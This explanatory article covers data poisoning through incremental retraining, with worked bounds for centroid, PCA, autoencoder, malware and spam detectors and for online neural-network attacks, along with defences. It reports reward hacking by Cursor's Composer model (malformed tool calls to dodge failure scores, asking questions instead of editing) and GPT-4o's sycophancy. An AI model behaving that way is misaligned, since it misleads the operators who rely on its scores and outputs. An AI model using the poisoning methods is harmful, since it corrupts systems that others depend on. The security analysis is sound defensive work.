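# Incremental retraining as an attack channel, and what signed models and retraining approval protect against

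## How deployed models are retrained, and who can influence the data

Incremental retraining updates an existing machine-learning model on new data instead of training a new model from the start. Spam filters, recommendation systems and malware detectors have long worked this way because mail, tastes and malware keep changing. Some operators of large language models, which generate text for chatbots and coding assistants, now also update their models this way, using records of how people use their products. Engineers also call recurring updates continual or online learning.

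If a model is retrained partly on data from users, a user can deliberately supply data that shifts its behavior a little with each update. This is called data poisoning. The attacker doesn't have to tamper with the stored model file, because the operator's own training run makes the change.

Many deployed models are not exposed to attacks through incremental retraining, because nobody updates them between releases. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes static models as the norm and proposes replacing them with a repeated loop of deployment and learning. *Position* (2026) argues that an operator who ignores the reward signals a deployed system receives gives up performance indefinitely. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tests an intermediate approach, in which agents store lessons from feedback in an external memory while their weights stay frozen. Someone could corrupt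 that memory too, but this is a different problem because the model is not retrained.

### Weights and the update step

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large language model) that turn an input into an output. To train the model, the operator chooses a loss L, which measures how badly the model does on a batch of examples. Software then computes the gradient ∇L, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. The update moves every weight a small distance in the opposite direction. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, write the rule for online learning in its basic form:

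θ(t+1) = θ(t) − β∇L

Here θ(t) stands for the weights after t updates, ∇L is the gradient on the newest batch, and β is the learning rate, which sets the step size.

The loss on a batch is usually an average over its examples, so the gradient is too. If an outsider supplies a share ε of the batch, the gradient is (1 − ε)∇L(honest) + ε∇L(outsider). Even a small share can have a large influence, because examples on which the model does badly tend to produce large gradients. After T updates, the weights equal the starting weights minus β times the sum of all T gradients. Later batches may offset an earlier batch's contribution to that sum, but the update rule never removes it.

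Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller or more specific set of data. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights. A less demanding alternative is to train an adapter, a small add-on set of weights, and leave the original weights unchanged. The most common kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It represents the change to an m × n weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices, one m × r and one r × n, with r much smaller than m or n. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and r = 16, the adapter holds about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the original matrix. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (2025) explains that the operator can later merge the adapter by adding this product to the original weights. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites experiments in which adapters shifted a model's word choices less than full fine-tuning did.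 An unmerged adapter is a separate file, so a security check that covers only the large base file will pass however much the adapter has changed.

### Turning user reactions into a training signal

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, the output receives a numerical reward, and the update makes high-reward outputs more likely. Chatbot developers have mostly based these rewards on the judgements of paid annotators. Users' reactions are far more plentiful, but they come from people the developer did not choose.

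Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI models, trains its Tab model on users' reactions. Tab suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts or ignores it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) illustrates the method with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing, though the reward actually in use is more complicated. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average. The model therefore does best by making a suggestion when p is above 25% and showing nothing otherwise. It learns this from the rewards rather than from an explicit rule, so anyone who can change users' reactions can change how the model behaves.

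Reactions can also be scarce. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes work at Meta using the heart emoji that users can attach to its chatbot's replies. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. The researchers trained a reward model, a second model that predicts whether a reply will receive a heart, on a million examples, and raised the share with hearts to 10%. Hearts were therefore about a hundred times more common in the training set than in the traffic. These figures don't show how many coordinated hearts would shift the chatbot, but a campaign would compete with the small number of genuine hearts rather than with all messages.

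When the heart reward was weighted most heavily, the chatbot received 28% more hearts in a live trial. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users tend to leave a heart when a conversation ends well, so training rewarded replies that ended the conversation, even when users did not want to end it.

### One retraining round in six stages

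Cursor's account of Composer, its model for larger programming tasks, is a good running example because it covers nearly the whole retraining cycle. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues wrote the account, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, while Cursor was still independent. Daily Dose of DS, a teaching site, dates it to March 2026. SpaceX bought Cursor that August and renamed the product Grok Build in November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). The account therefore describes practice at one time, and its figures are the company's own.

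A round of retraining starts when the operator collects data. Cursor's editor records how users respond to the Composer model, and each round takes in billions of tokens (word fragments) from sessions with the currently deployed checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights).

The operator then filters the data, which generally means removing duplicates, spam, private material and damaged records, and deciding how the rest should count. Cursor condenses the interactions into reward signals at this point. Operators choose how much else to remove. Han and colleagues tried screening their heart data for examples that rewarded unsafe replies, saw only marginal benefit, and kept the adversarial examples in, relying on a separate safety reward to counteract them.

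In the third stage, training, Cursor adjusts all of Composer's weights rather than training an adapter. The starting model may come from outside the company. Rush says in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor made this version by further training Kimi K2.5, an open base model.

Next, the operator tests the candidate. Cursor runs it on suites of programming tasks, including its own CursorBench, and looks for significant regressions, where the new checkpoint does worse than the last one.

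A careful operator then signs the resulting model file, attaching a cryptographic value that shows the holder of a given key endorsed that exact file. Jackson and colleagues do not mention signing, but it belongs in the general pattern because it is the usual protection against someone swapping the file afterwards.

Finally, the operator deploys the checkpoint, and its outputs supply data for the next round. At Cursor the cycle takes about five hours, which would allow about 33 checkpoints a week. For Tab, the smaller model, rolling out a checkpoint and gathering the next step's data takes 1.5 to 2 hours. By contrast, OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in roughly its first year.

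Developers have a technical reason to retrain quickly. These methods assume that the data come from the same model that the update will change. Once the weights change, earlier user reactions describe the old model, and Cursor's engineers warn that training on them raises the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. This favours short rounds, which leave little time for human review. The gains are real but modest. In live comparisons for Composer 1.5, edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

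Other developers can build the same loop. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a training framework in which one component receives users' accept and reject decisions, another computes rewards and a third updates the weights.

### Two faults that nobody planted

Composer learned two behaviors its developers did not want. Both are examples of reward hacking, in which training reinforces behavior that scores well but does not serve the purpose of the score.

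The first came from a filtering rule. Composer calls tools, for example to read a file or run a command, and Cursor originally discarded every training example in which the call was malformed. A failed attempt at a hard task received a negative reward, while a discarded example counted as zero. As with Tab, zero was the better outcome whenever the expected reward for trying was negative, but here nobody intended that incentive. Composer began to emit malformed calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and scoring them as failures.

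The second fault arose because part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so code it did not write could not count against it. Training therefore favoured asking the user a clarifying question over making a risky edit. Some clarifying questions are welcome, which made the fault harder to recognise, but nothing in the reward function reversed the incentive, and without intervention the rate of editing fell steeply. Cursor's staff caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward. Their post includes a chart of Composer's edit percentage over time and does not credit the test suites with the discovery. A suite that scores finished tasks would not necessarily detect a gradual rise in clarifying questions.

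Jackson and colleagues draw a fairly optimistic lesson. They argue that a model that cheats in a simulated environment gets a higher score, while real users complain, so each hack works as a bug report. I think the argument is sound for faults that annoy many people. But it depends, as they say, on the reward capturing what users want, which it did not do in either of these cases. It also assumes that users are honest. If the people behind some of the accounts supplying feedback want the faulty behavior, their approval counts as evidence that the update worked.

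OpenAI had a related problem at much larger scale when an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model markedly sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment that several changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout. No attacker took part in any of these episodes, but they show that ordinary reactions, passing through an ordinary pipeline, can change a model's behaviour in ways its operator did not choose. Doing the same on purpose would be harder for a small group, because its members would have to outweigh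 everyone else, and these episodes do not show that it is possible.

### Five levels of access

The table ranks potential attackers by what they can do to a retraining round. A person "reaches" a stage if they can supply or alter the material handled there, and the effect then carries into later stages.

| Level of access | What the person can do | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|
| Sending ordinary inputs | Write prompts, emails or files that the operator may keep | Collect |
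| Giving feedback | Attach a reaction or rating to an output | Collect; also test, where live trials count reactions |
| Contributing data | Supply whole examples, often with labels | Collect; also test, where test cases come from the same pool |
| Operating the pipeline | Change filters, rewards, training code or pass marks | Collect, filter, train and test; also sign and deploy, where these run automatically |
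| Writing to the model store | Edit or replace a saved checkpoint | Deploy; also sign, if the swap comes first, and train, if the next round starts from the altered file |

The first two levels are hard to separate. Cursor treats a dissatisfied follow-up message as a signal, so a Composer user gives feedback just by continuing the conversation.

Feedback has an entry under "test" because, in both of the following cases, the same kind of user reaction helps to shape the model and then to approve it. Before the sycophancy episode, OpenAI tested the new model on a small number of users with measures such as thumbs-up rates, and the favourable result helped persuade the company to launch. Han and colleagues found that their model for predicting heart reactions tracked the real change in the rate of those reactions across ten chatbot versions with a correlation of 0.95, and they recommend it as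 one check among several before release.

Most documented attacks are at the lower levels. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists three in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Users of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that updated in real time, corrupted it within a day of its release on Twitter in 2016. Around the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's filter. Both attacks required only ordinary inputs. In the third case, someone contributed data by submitting near-copies of a ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform so that the VirusTotal service would misclassify it. NIST also cautions that poisoning is difficult in practice because it requires some control over training. All three attackers got that control by waiting until the model was public and counting on its next update.

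High request volume gives some protection against hostile data. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so ten thousand hostile ones would be 0.0025% of the total. The protection is weaker for a rarely used language or programming library, where a few accounts might supply most of the data. Cursor says it is exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations, which would have fewer users, each contributing a larger share of the training signal.

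### Poisoning, tampering and what the attacker wants

Data poisoning means supplying or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wishes. Anyone at the first three levels can do this, as can a pipeline operator. Weight tampering means changing or replacing the stored weight file without going through training, and it requires the fifth level. NIST similarly distinguishes data poisoning from "model poisoning", though the latter also covers systems in which many devices send in their own weight updates. The distinction determines which defences apply. A signature check detects weight tampering that happens after signing, but it doesn't detect poisoning, because the operator signed the poisoned version.

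Some attackers aim to degrade the model for everyone, as when a spammer tries to make a filter block so much legitimate mail that people switch it off. According to NIST, operators can usually detect these attacks by monitoring standard measures such as accuracy, because the attacks lower them sharply.

Other attackers want to change one behaviour, such as how a malware detector classifies one family of files or which software package a coding assistant recommends. These attacks may barely affect overall accuracy, and NIST calls them "notoriously challenging to defend against".

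A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase or a small patch in an image. The attacker has to get the trigger into the training data and later into an input to the finished model. On a public service, anyone with an account can do the second. A test suite will almost certainly not include the trigger unless its author knows what it is.

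## How small shifts add up when a detector retrains on its own traffic

For most models, nobody can calculate how far an attacker could push the weights over many updates, because the effect of each batch depends on what the model has already learned. Researchers have solved one simple case exactly. In that case, the outcome depends mainly on how long the model keeps old data and what share of the new data the attacker supplies.

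An anomaly detector learns what normal data look like and raises an alarm at anything too different. Network operators use these detectors to spot break-ins, and retrain them because normal traffic changes with the time of day and the software in use.

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) analyses a detector that treats each observation as a point in space. A web request, for example, can become a point whose coordinates count the short byte sequences in it. The detector computes the average of its training points, called the centroid, and draws a ball of fixed radius r around it. It accepts points inside the ball and flags those outside. When it retrains, it uses only points it has accepted, which keeps obviously hostile data out. The paper offers this design as an illustration, not as the state of the art, but *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly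 Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) lists a number of intrusion detectors that work on the same principle.

The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular point A, which currently lies outside the ball. They can add new data but cannot alter or delete existing data. Each new training point pulls the centroid toward itself by a fraction of the distance between them, so points further out in the direction of A move the centroid more. The detector discards any point outside the ball, so the best choice is a point on the edge of the ball, on the straight line from the centroid to A. The detector accepts each such point without raising an alarm. Retraining on it moves the whole ball slightly closer to A, and the attacker can then place the next point slightly further out.

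### How far the centroid can move

D is the distance the centroid has moved toward A, measured in radii of the ball. At D = 3, the ball has moved one and a half times its diameter.

Suppose first that the detector starts with n points, keeps everything, and retrains after every new point. When the k-th attack point arrives, the average covers n + k points, so the new one has a weight of 1/(n + k). It lies one radius ahead of the centroid and therefore moves it by 1/(n + k) of a radius. After i attack points the total is:

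D = 1/(n+1) + 1/(n+2) + … + 1/(n+i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

The inequality holds because each term is smaller than the area under the curve 1/x over the unit interval just before it, and those areas add up to ln(n + i) − ln(n). Turning it round gives the number of points the attacker needs:

i ≥ n(e^D − 1)

With n = 1,000 and D = 3, that is at least 19,086 points. The number needed grows exponentially, since each further radius multiplies the size of the whole data set by about 2.7. Kloft and Laskov credit the result to Nelson and Joseph (2006) and give their own proof.

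The weight of old data protects the detector. But a detector that keeps all its old data adapts more and more slowly to legitimate changes in traffic, which defeats the purpose of retraining it. Most operators would rather use a fixed-size window, in which each new point replaces an old one.

In the simplest version the software stores only the centroid and treats each new point as replacing one n-th of it. The new point then always has a weight of 1/n, however long the attack has been running, and each attack point moves the centroid by 1/n of a radius:

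D = i/n

Moving the ball three radii now takes 3,000 points instead of 19,086. Kloft and Laskov prove that the same result holds on average for a detector that drops a random old point each time. They argue that dropping the oldest point is no safer. If anything, the attacker does better at first, because the points leaving the window are legitimate ones that slowed the centroid's movement.

Another rule replaces the new point's nearest neighbour, so that the training set stays varied. In simulations with a window of 100 points, this slowed the attacker when the data had only a few dimensions, but the shift still grew in a straight line. With many dimensions, as in real network data, the rule did worse than simply replacing part of the average.

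### When honest users supply most of the data

So far the attacker has supplied every new point. Now suppose that each incoming point comes from the attacker with probability ν and otherwise from honest users, whose data remain centred where they were at the start. An attack point moves the centroid forward by 1/n of a radius, as before. An honest point lies, on average, D radii behind the centroid, so it pulls it back by D/n. The expected change with each incoming point is:

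ν/n − (1 − ν)D/n

D starts at zero, and the attacker makes progress. As D grows, so does the backward pull, until the two terms cancel at D = ν/(1 − ν). The expected shift never exceeds this value, however long the attack lasts, but it gets close fairly quickly, as the last column of the table shows.

| Attacker's share of incoming data | Ceiling on the expected shift, in radii | Ceiling if the operator caps false alarms at 0.5% | Incoming points until the shift is halfway there (n = 1,000) |
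|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.058 | about 730 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.256 | about 870 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.01 | about 1,390 |

The attacker would need to supply 75% of the data to move the ball three radii. This is a much stronger guarantee than that of the detector that keeps everything, which takes exponential effort to move but always lets a patient attacker through eventually.

The second column assumes that the detector goes on accepting all honest points even after the ball has moved, an assumption Kloft and Laskov themselves call rather artificial. In reality, a shifted ball leaves some honest data outside. The detector discards those points, so they no longer pull the centroid back, and the attacker's share of the remaining data rises. A ball that has moved a full radius would exclude a good deal of ordinary traffic, so the assumption fails for the 50% row in particular.

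Kloft and Laskov replace it with a rule for the operator. If the detector rejects more than a share α of honest points, the operator restores a safe earlier version and temporarily switches off learning. With this rule the ceiling becomes (ν + α(1 − ν))/((1 − ν)(1 − α)), which for a small α is almost the same as before. The guarantee therefore depends on someone measuring false alarms and acting on them. The operator must also be able to keep ν low, for instance by limiting how much data any one source supplies, and not be fooled by an attacker with many accounts.

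All these proofs assume an unusually capable attacker, who knows the algorithm, the training data and the exact position of the centroid at every moment, and who can place a data point anywhere. Kloft and Laskov defend the assumption about knowledge by arguing that someone who can watch the traffic to the same server sees roughly what the detector sees. An attacker who knows less will do worse, so the ceilings still hold. The assumption about honest users is less safe, because if ordinary traffic drifts toward A, the backward pull weakens and the detector moves further than the formula allows.

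### Why frequent retraining helps the attacker

These formulas apply to a detector that retrains after every point. Operators more often collect a batch first, and Barreno and colleagues worked out how much the number of retraining rounds matters. In their model, the attacker supplies all the data and the detector starts with no honest points.

In a single round the attacker cannot move the centroid by more than one radius, no matter how many points they send, because every point has to lie inside the ball as it currently stands. They can only go further out after a retraining has moved the ball. Let M₁, M₂ and so on be the total number of points after each round. The new points in round j make up a fraction 1 − Mⱼ₋₁/Mⱼ of the data and all lie one radius ahead, so the centroid moves by that fraction of a radius. The first round moves it a full radius because there is nothing to hold it back.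 Over T rounds:

D = T − (M₁/M₂ + M₂/M₃ + … + M₍T−1₎/M₍T₎)

The attacker wants the sum in brackets to be small. If they start with one point and send M in total, the ratios in it multiply to 1/M, and numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are all equal. The best plan is therefore to enlarge the data set by the same factor in every round, which gives the bound:

M ≥ ((T − 1)/(T − D))^(T − 1)

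For D = 3 and four rounds, M is 27, because the attacker sends 1 point, then 2, 6 and 18, tripling the total each time. With ten rounds the bound drops to about 9.6, and as the number of rounds grows it approaches e², or about 7.4. The true minimum is 11, since the attacker can only send whole points. With only four rounds, each one has to move the centroid a long way, so the new points must outnumber all the points sent earlier. More rounds allow smaller moves, which need far fewer new points.

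These counts are tiny only because the model contains no honest data. In the earlier example, where the detector never discards its 1,000 honest points, the same reasoning gives 255,000 attack points over four rounds and about 34,400 over ten. With more rounds, the count falls toward 19,086, the figure for continuous retraining. Cursor's five-hour cycle for Composer would allow 33 rounds in a week, and an attacker would need about 22,200 points against a centroid detector retrained that often. Composer is a far more complicated model, so that number doesn't transfer, but an operator who shortens the cycle to keep the data fresh should expect some reduction in the number of points an attacker needs.

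### Real web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested their formulas on 2,950 web requests recorded at Fraunhofer FIRST, a research institute in Berlin. They generated 69 attacks of 20 types with Metasploit, a standard security testing tool, and edited everything but the harmful part to resemble normal requests.

The attacks lay very close to the boundary. Their typical distance from it ranged from 0.058 to 0.179 radii depending on the type, so an attacker had to move the ball by less than a fifth of a radius, far less than the three radii in the worked example. When the attacker controlled all incoming data and the detector used the nearest-neighbour rule with 250 training points, every type of attack succeeded after the attacker had overwritten at most 35% of the training set, which took fewer than 90 requests.

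Attacks are harder when honest traffic keeps arriving. Setting the ceiling on the detector's shift equal to the distance an attack has to cover gives the smallest share of traffic the attacker must supply to succeed. This critical share ranged from 5.5% for the easiest type of attack to 15.2% for the hardest. Kloft and Laskov then simulated the hardest one, an exploit against a Microsoft web server. It failed when the attacker supplied 14% of the traffic and succeeded at 16%, consistent with the predicted 15.2%.

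Supplying 15% of the traffic would take enormous bandwidth on a busy site, but one machine could do it on a server that gets a few hundred requests a day. The attack is also harder in practice because the ideal attack point is a list of numbers that may not correspond to any valid web request. Kloft and Laskov had to approximate it by joining pieces of real requests, and they warn that this can produce very long requests, which an administrator might notice. Their attacks advanced at about half the speed the simplest formula predicts, which they attribute to such approximations.

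They suggest holding back new training data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false-alarm rate before the detector learns from it. In their tests, an alarm limit of 0.5% was loose enough that small disturbances did not set it off.

### Slow poisoning of a network monitor

The centroid detector is easy to analyse partly because it is crude. Several of the same researchers at Berkeley then studied a more realistic target, a monitor for a large network's backbone. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions in which data vary most. The monitor treats those directions as normal traffic and raises an alarm when too much traffic falls outside them.

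PCA bases its model of normal traffic on whatever varies most. An attacker who plans to flood one route through the network can therefore send irregular junk traffic, called chaff, along that route in the weeks before. The extra variation makes PCA include the route in its model of normal traffic, and the monitor then misses the flood.

The researchers call the slow version of this attack *boiling frog*, after the story of a frog that fails to notice the water heating up. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* (2009) reports that spreading the attack over several retraining periods greatly reduces the amount of chaff while making the attack only moderately longer. Barreno and colleagues' bound has the same trade-off, though for a quite different kind of model.

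Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, tested the attack on data from Abilene, a US research network with 12 points and 144 possible flows between them. The monitor retrained every week, and the attacker increased the chaff each week by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15%. At 5% and 15%, the share of attacks that the monitor missed rose significantly within a few weeks. The slower schedules took many weeks to get as far but were harder to notice. Because the growth compounds, a tenfold increase in chaff takes about 17 weeks at 15% a week and 47 weeks at 5%, but more than four years at 1%, and few attackers could count on the network staying the same for that long.

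*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) presents a defence, a detector called ANTIDOTE that replaces ordinary PCA with PCA-Grid, which measures variation in a way that a minority of extreme values cannot easily distort. ANTIDOTE also needs a new alarm threshold, because the standard one would have flagged too much normal traffic with PCA-Grid. In Nelson's comparison, ANTIDOTE and the PCA detector performed about equally well on clean data. With 10% chaff, the PCA detector became much worse at telling attacks from normal traffic, while ANTIDOTE became only slightly worse.

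PCA-Grid also had a benefit unrelated to poisoning. Ordinary PCA already treated the flows between Chicago and Los Angeles as part of the normal pattern, so an attacker could have hidden there without any preparation. PCA-Grid left no flow that exposed. However, the 10% comparison covers chaff that arrives within a single training period, so it is better evidence about sudden poisoning than about slow poisoning.

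### Neural detectors in a water plant

Kravchik and Shabtai have published conflicting results on whether neural networks resist an accumulation of small shifts better than averages and principal components do. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) concluded that they do, at least in industrial plants, but results the pair published within a year point the other way.

Their data came from a scaled-down water-treatment plant in Singapore, built for security experiments. The data contain 51 sensor and equipment readings for every second of seven days of normal operation and four days that included 36 attacks. In a typical attack, someone falsifies a level sensor's reading so that a full tank appears nearly empty and the pumps overfill it. The detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it. Because it was trained on normal readings, it reconstructs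 abnormal ones badly, and a large error triggers an alarm.

The attacker controlled a sensor and knew everything about the detector, including when it would retrain. The attacker fed the detector readings that moved gradually toward those needed for the attack, each close enough to normal to avoid an alarm. Kravchik and Shabtai wrote two algorithms to find such readings and tested them on ten attacks from the recordings.

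Neither poisoning algorithm could get the detector to accept any of the ten attacks at full strength. When the researchers scaled the attacks down, four got through, though one of those was so mild that the detector missed it even without poisoning. Adding two related sensors to the detector's input stopped three of the four, and a stricter alarm threshold stopped the other. Kravchik and Shabtai suggested that the physical dependencies between water levels, flows and pumps helped the detector, because a false reading on one sensor conflicts with the others.

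Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, then ran a revised version of the experiment with seven of the attacks, and this time most of them worked. When the detector processed very short stretches of data, the simpler algorithm succeeded with all seven, and five of those needed only one or two poisoning samples, each a whole stretch of false signal rather than a single reading. Across four lengths of data, the simpler algorithm succeeded in 25 of the 28 combinations of attack and length, and the more elaborate algorithm in 20.

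The reversal is especially clear in two of the attacks. In 2020, monitoring four sensors on the first water tank was enough to block both attacks, even in weakened form. In 2021 the detector monitored the same four sensors, but the attacker got past it with one or two samples when the stretches of data were short.

The two experiments differ in too many ways to say exactly why their results differ. The later one used a different training procedure and limited the range of values the network could output. It also simulated the attacks by altering normal recordings, because nobody knew what the true sensor readings had been during the original attacks. Simulated attacks may be easier to hide than the recorded ones, some of which pushed a sensor far beyond any value the detector had seen. Even so, the 2020 result is weak support for the idea that neural detectors are naturally resistant. In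 the later study's tests on artificial signals, an attacker with unlimited time could get the detector to accept almost any target.

Detectors that examined longer stretches of data generally forced the attacker to use more samples. Lowering the alarm threshold did too, and below a certain point it stopped the attack altogether. Kravchik and colleagues found they could reduce the threshold to a quarter of its usual value without causing false alarms on the plant's data. The threshold's effect agrees with the simple theory, where a lower threshold is like a smaller ball. The number of samples an attack needs depends on the target's distance measured in radii, and the same target is more radii away when the ball is smaller.

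### Malware detectors that train on the unusual

The detectors described so far all learn from data they classify as normal. Malware detectors often learn from unusual files instead, because new malicious programs look different from old ones, which makes unusual files the most useful to learn from. Some companies therefore run a drift detector alongside the malware classifier to pick out the most unusual files. Analysts inspect those files, and the classifier trains on them. This gives an attacker who wants to get a file into the training set a reason to make it look unusual.

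Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, studied an attack on a malware classifier and a drift detector together. To succeed, a malicious file had to pass the classifier as harmless and stay out of the files that the drift detector sent to analysts, which numbered 500 in most tests. The attacker knew only a tenth of the training data and could not give any file a false label. The attacker tried to plant a backdoor by adding a hidden trigger pattern to harmless programs and submitting them with the correct label.

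The attack often worked, but against CADE, a widely studied drift detector, sending more poisoned files could lower the attacker's success rate, contrary to what the centroid theory would suggest. Yang and colleagues attribute this to CADE's autoencoder, which has to reconstruct every training file accurately. When many files carry the same pattern, the autoencoder distinguishes them by spreading them out, away from the centre of the harmless group, so malware with the pattern begins to look unusual again.

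The experiment covers only one retraining, and it favors the attacker by assuming that all the newly added files are poisoned. It is still a good reason not to assume that more hostile data always means a larger shift. The attacker may not need poisoning at all. When Yang and colleagues added a pattern to malicious Windows files without touching the training data, an ordinary classifier accepted more than three-quarters of them, even with the smallest pattern they tried.

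### Spam filters and the size of a safe share

An attacker with 1% of the data can do almost nothing to the centroid detector, because the ceiling of ν/(1 − ν) limits the shift to about a hundredth of a radius. Nelson's experiments with SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter, show that an attacker with the same share can do serious damage to a different kind of detector.

SpamBayes learns how strongly each word indicates spam. Nelson trained it on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and then added attack emails packed with ordinary words from a dictionary. The filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam and blocked legitimate mail. Adding 101 attack emails, 1% of the total, made it unusable. A single email can change the scores of thousands of words at once, whereas each point in the centroid detector can pull only as far as the edge of the ball. Many of those words are also rare,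 so the filter has little other evidence about them.

A spammer with many accounts could also try to mislead a large commercial filter by reporting spam as legitimate. The millions of emails in the Gmail case do not by themselves show how dangerous such attacks are, because the effect also depends on how much weight the filter gives each message or report.

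## Steering a neural network one training batch at a time

The effect of a training batch on a neural network depends on the network's current weights, so an attacker who can see those weights can choose each batch accordingly. An attacker who poisons a fixed dataset has to finish before training starts and can't make corrections later. Training software also usually shuffles a fixed dataset, so this attacker doesn't control the order in which the network sees the poisoned examples.

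Order matters for a mathematical reason. Suppose the network takes one training step on batch 1 and then one on batch 2. If g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the two batches at the starting weights, the total change in the weights is approximately:

−β(g₁ + g₂) + β²H₂g₁

H₂, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on batch 2, describes how that batch's gradient changes as the weights move. If the batches swap places, the last term becomes β²H₁g₂. The learning rate β is small, so this term is tiny for any one pair of batches. But an attacker who chooses hundreds of batches can make such terms add up, using early batches to change the effect of later ones.

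### Poisoning as a control problem

Control theory deals with steering a system, such as a chemical plant, by choosing an input at each moment. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, treated the victim's training as a system of this kind. The state consists of the model's current weights and the next honest example. The attacker's action is to replace that example with an altered one. The model then updates on the altered example, another honest example arrives at random, and the attacker acts again. Each step has a running cost:

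cost = λ × (distance from the attacker's goal) + (size of the alteration)

The attacker's goal might be a particular set of weights, or a wrong answer on one chosen input. The second term penalises changes to the data, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The attacker tries to minimise the expected sum of all future costs. In the experiments, each cost counted 1% less for every step of delay, so a cost 100 steps away counted for about 37% of its full value.

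Wang and Chaudhuri's earlier formulation also had a final cost, which depends on the model at the end of the attack. Zhang and colleagues omit it because in their version the learning never ends. They also drop Wang and Chaudhuri's assumption that the attacker knows all the future data. Their attacker uses past data to guess the next examples, plans a sequence of alterations, carries out only the first, and then plans again.

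In a small test, the data came from two clusters centred at −1 and +1, and the victim had to learn the two centres, starting from guesses of −2 and +2. The attacker wanted to push the guesses the wrong way, to −3 and +3. Over 500 steps, the attacker's total penalty was 3,643 with no attack and 3,372 for a greedy attacker, who minimised the penalty at each step separately. The planning attacker reduced it to 1,265, close to the 1,256 achieved by an attacker who knew all the future data. The planner made large, heavily penalised alterations early on to move the guesses, and then needed only small ones to hold them in place.

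Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison in ten tests on real data. The planner matched the all-knowing attacker in the seven where it could look 80 steps ahead, while the greedy attacker did little better than no attack. But the greedy attacker is a weak baseline. In the five tests on logistic regression, a simple classifier, altering an example changes only the next model, so an attacker who considers only the current step has no reason to alter anything.

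The attacked models were also far simpler than a neural network, with at most 30 inputs, yet the researchers allowed up to 24 hours of computing to plan 300 alterations. Their theorem bounds how much the attacker loses by having to estimate the distribution of the data. With a 1% discount per step, the bound is informative only if the estimate's total error is below about 0.01 on a scale that runs to 2. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem that an attacker can manage without knowing future data.

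### Quiet updates before a sudden collapse

Another weakness of a greedy attack on a neural network is that accuracy falls step by step, which gives the operator time to stop training. Pang and colleagues designed their attack to avoid this. During what they call the accumulative phase, the attacker leaves accuracy almost unchanged over many updates while making the model increasingly sensitive to one particular later batch, the trigger batch. A single update on that batch then causes the drop in accuracy. Unlike a backdoor trigger, the trigger batch acts during training, so the attacker doesn't need to send any input to the finished model.

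Let g(test) be the gradient on a set of held-out test examples and g(later) the gradient on the trigger batch. One update on the trigger batch changes the test loss by approximately −β g(test) · g(later), where β is the learning rate. The inner product g(test) · g(later) is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. In a healthy model it is normally positive, so learning from the new batch also improves performance on the test examples. The attacker wants to make it strongly negative, so that learning from the batch ruins performance on everything else.

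During the quiet phase, the attacker alters each batch to produce a gradient u that makes the following as large as possible:

u · [g(now) + λ∇(g(test) · g(later))]

The first term, g(now), is the gradient the unaltered batch would have produced. Keeping u close to it preserves accuracy, because the model keeps learning roughly what it should. The second term is the direction of weight change that increases the inner product fastest. Training moves the weights against u, so aligning u with this direction makes the inner product fall. The number λ sets how much the attacker values sensitivity relative to accuracy. It is separate from the λ in the running cost, which plays a similar balancing role.

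Pang and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. They first trained a network normally for 40 epochs (passes through the training data), or 20,000 updates. In one run, one ordinary poisoned batch then reduced its accuracy from 83.38% to 72.07%. In the other, 1,000 quiet updates left accuracy at 82.09%, and a single update on a clean batch then reduced it to 27.66%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

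An operator would have trouble tracing such a collapse because the batch that set it off contains nothing wrong. Restoring the checkpoint from just before the collapse would recover the accuracy but leave the weights sensitive to the same batch, so the operator would have to restore a version from before the quiet phase.

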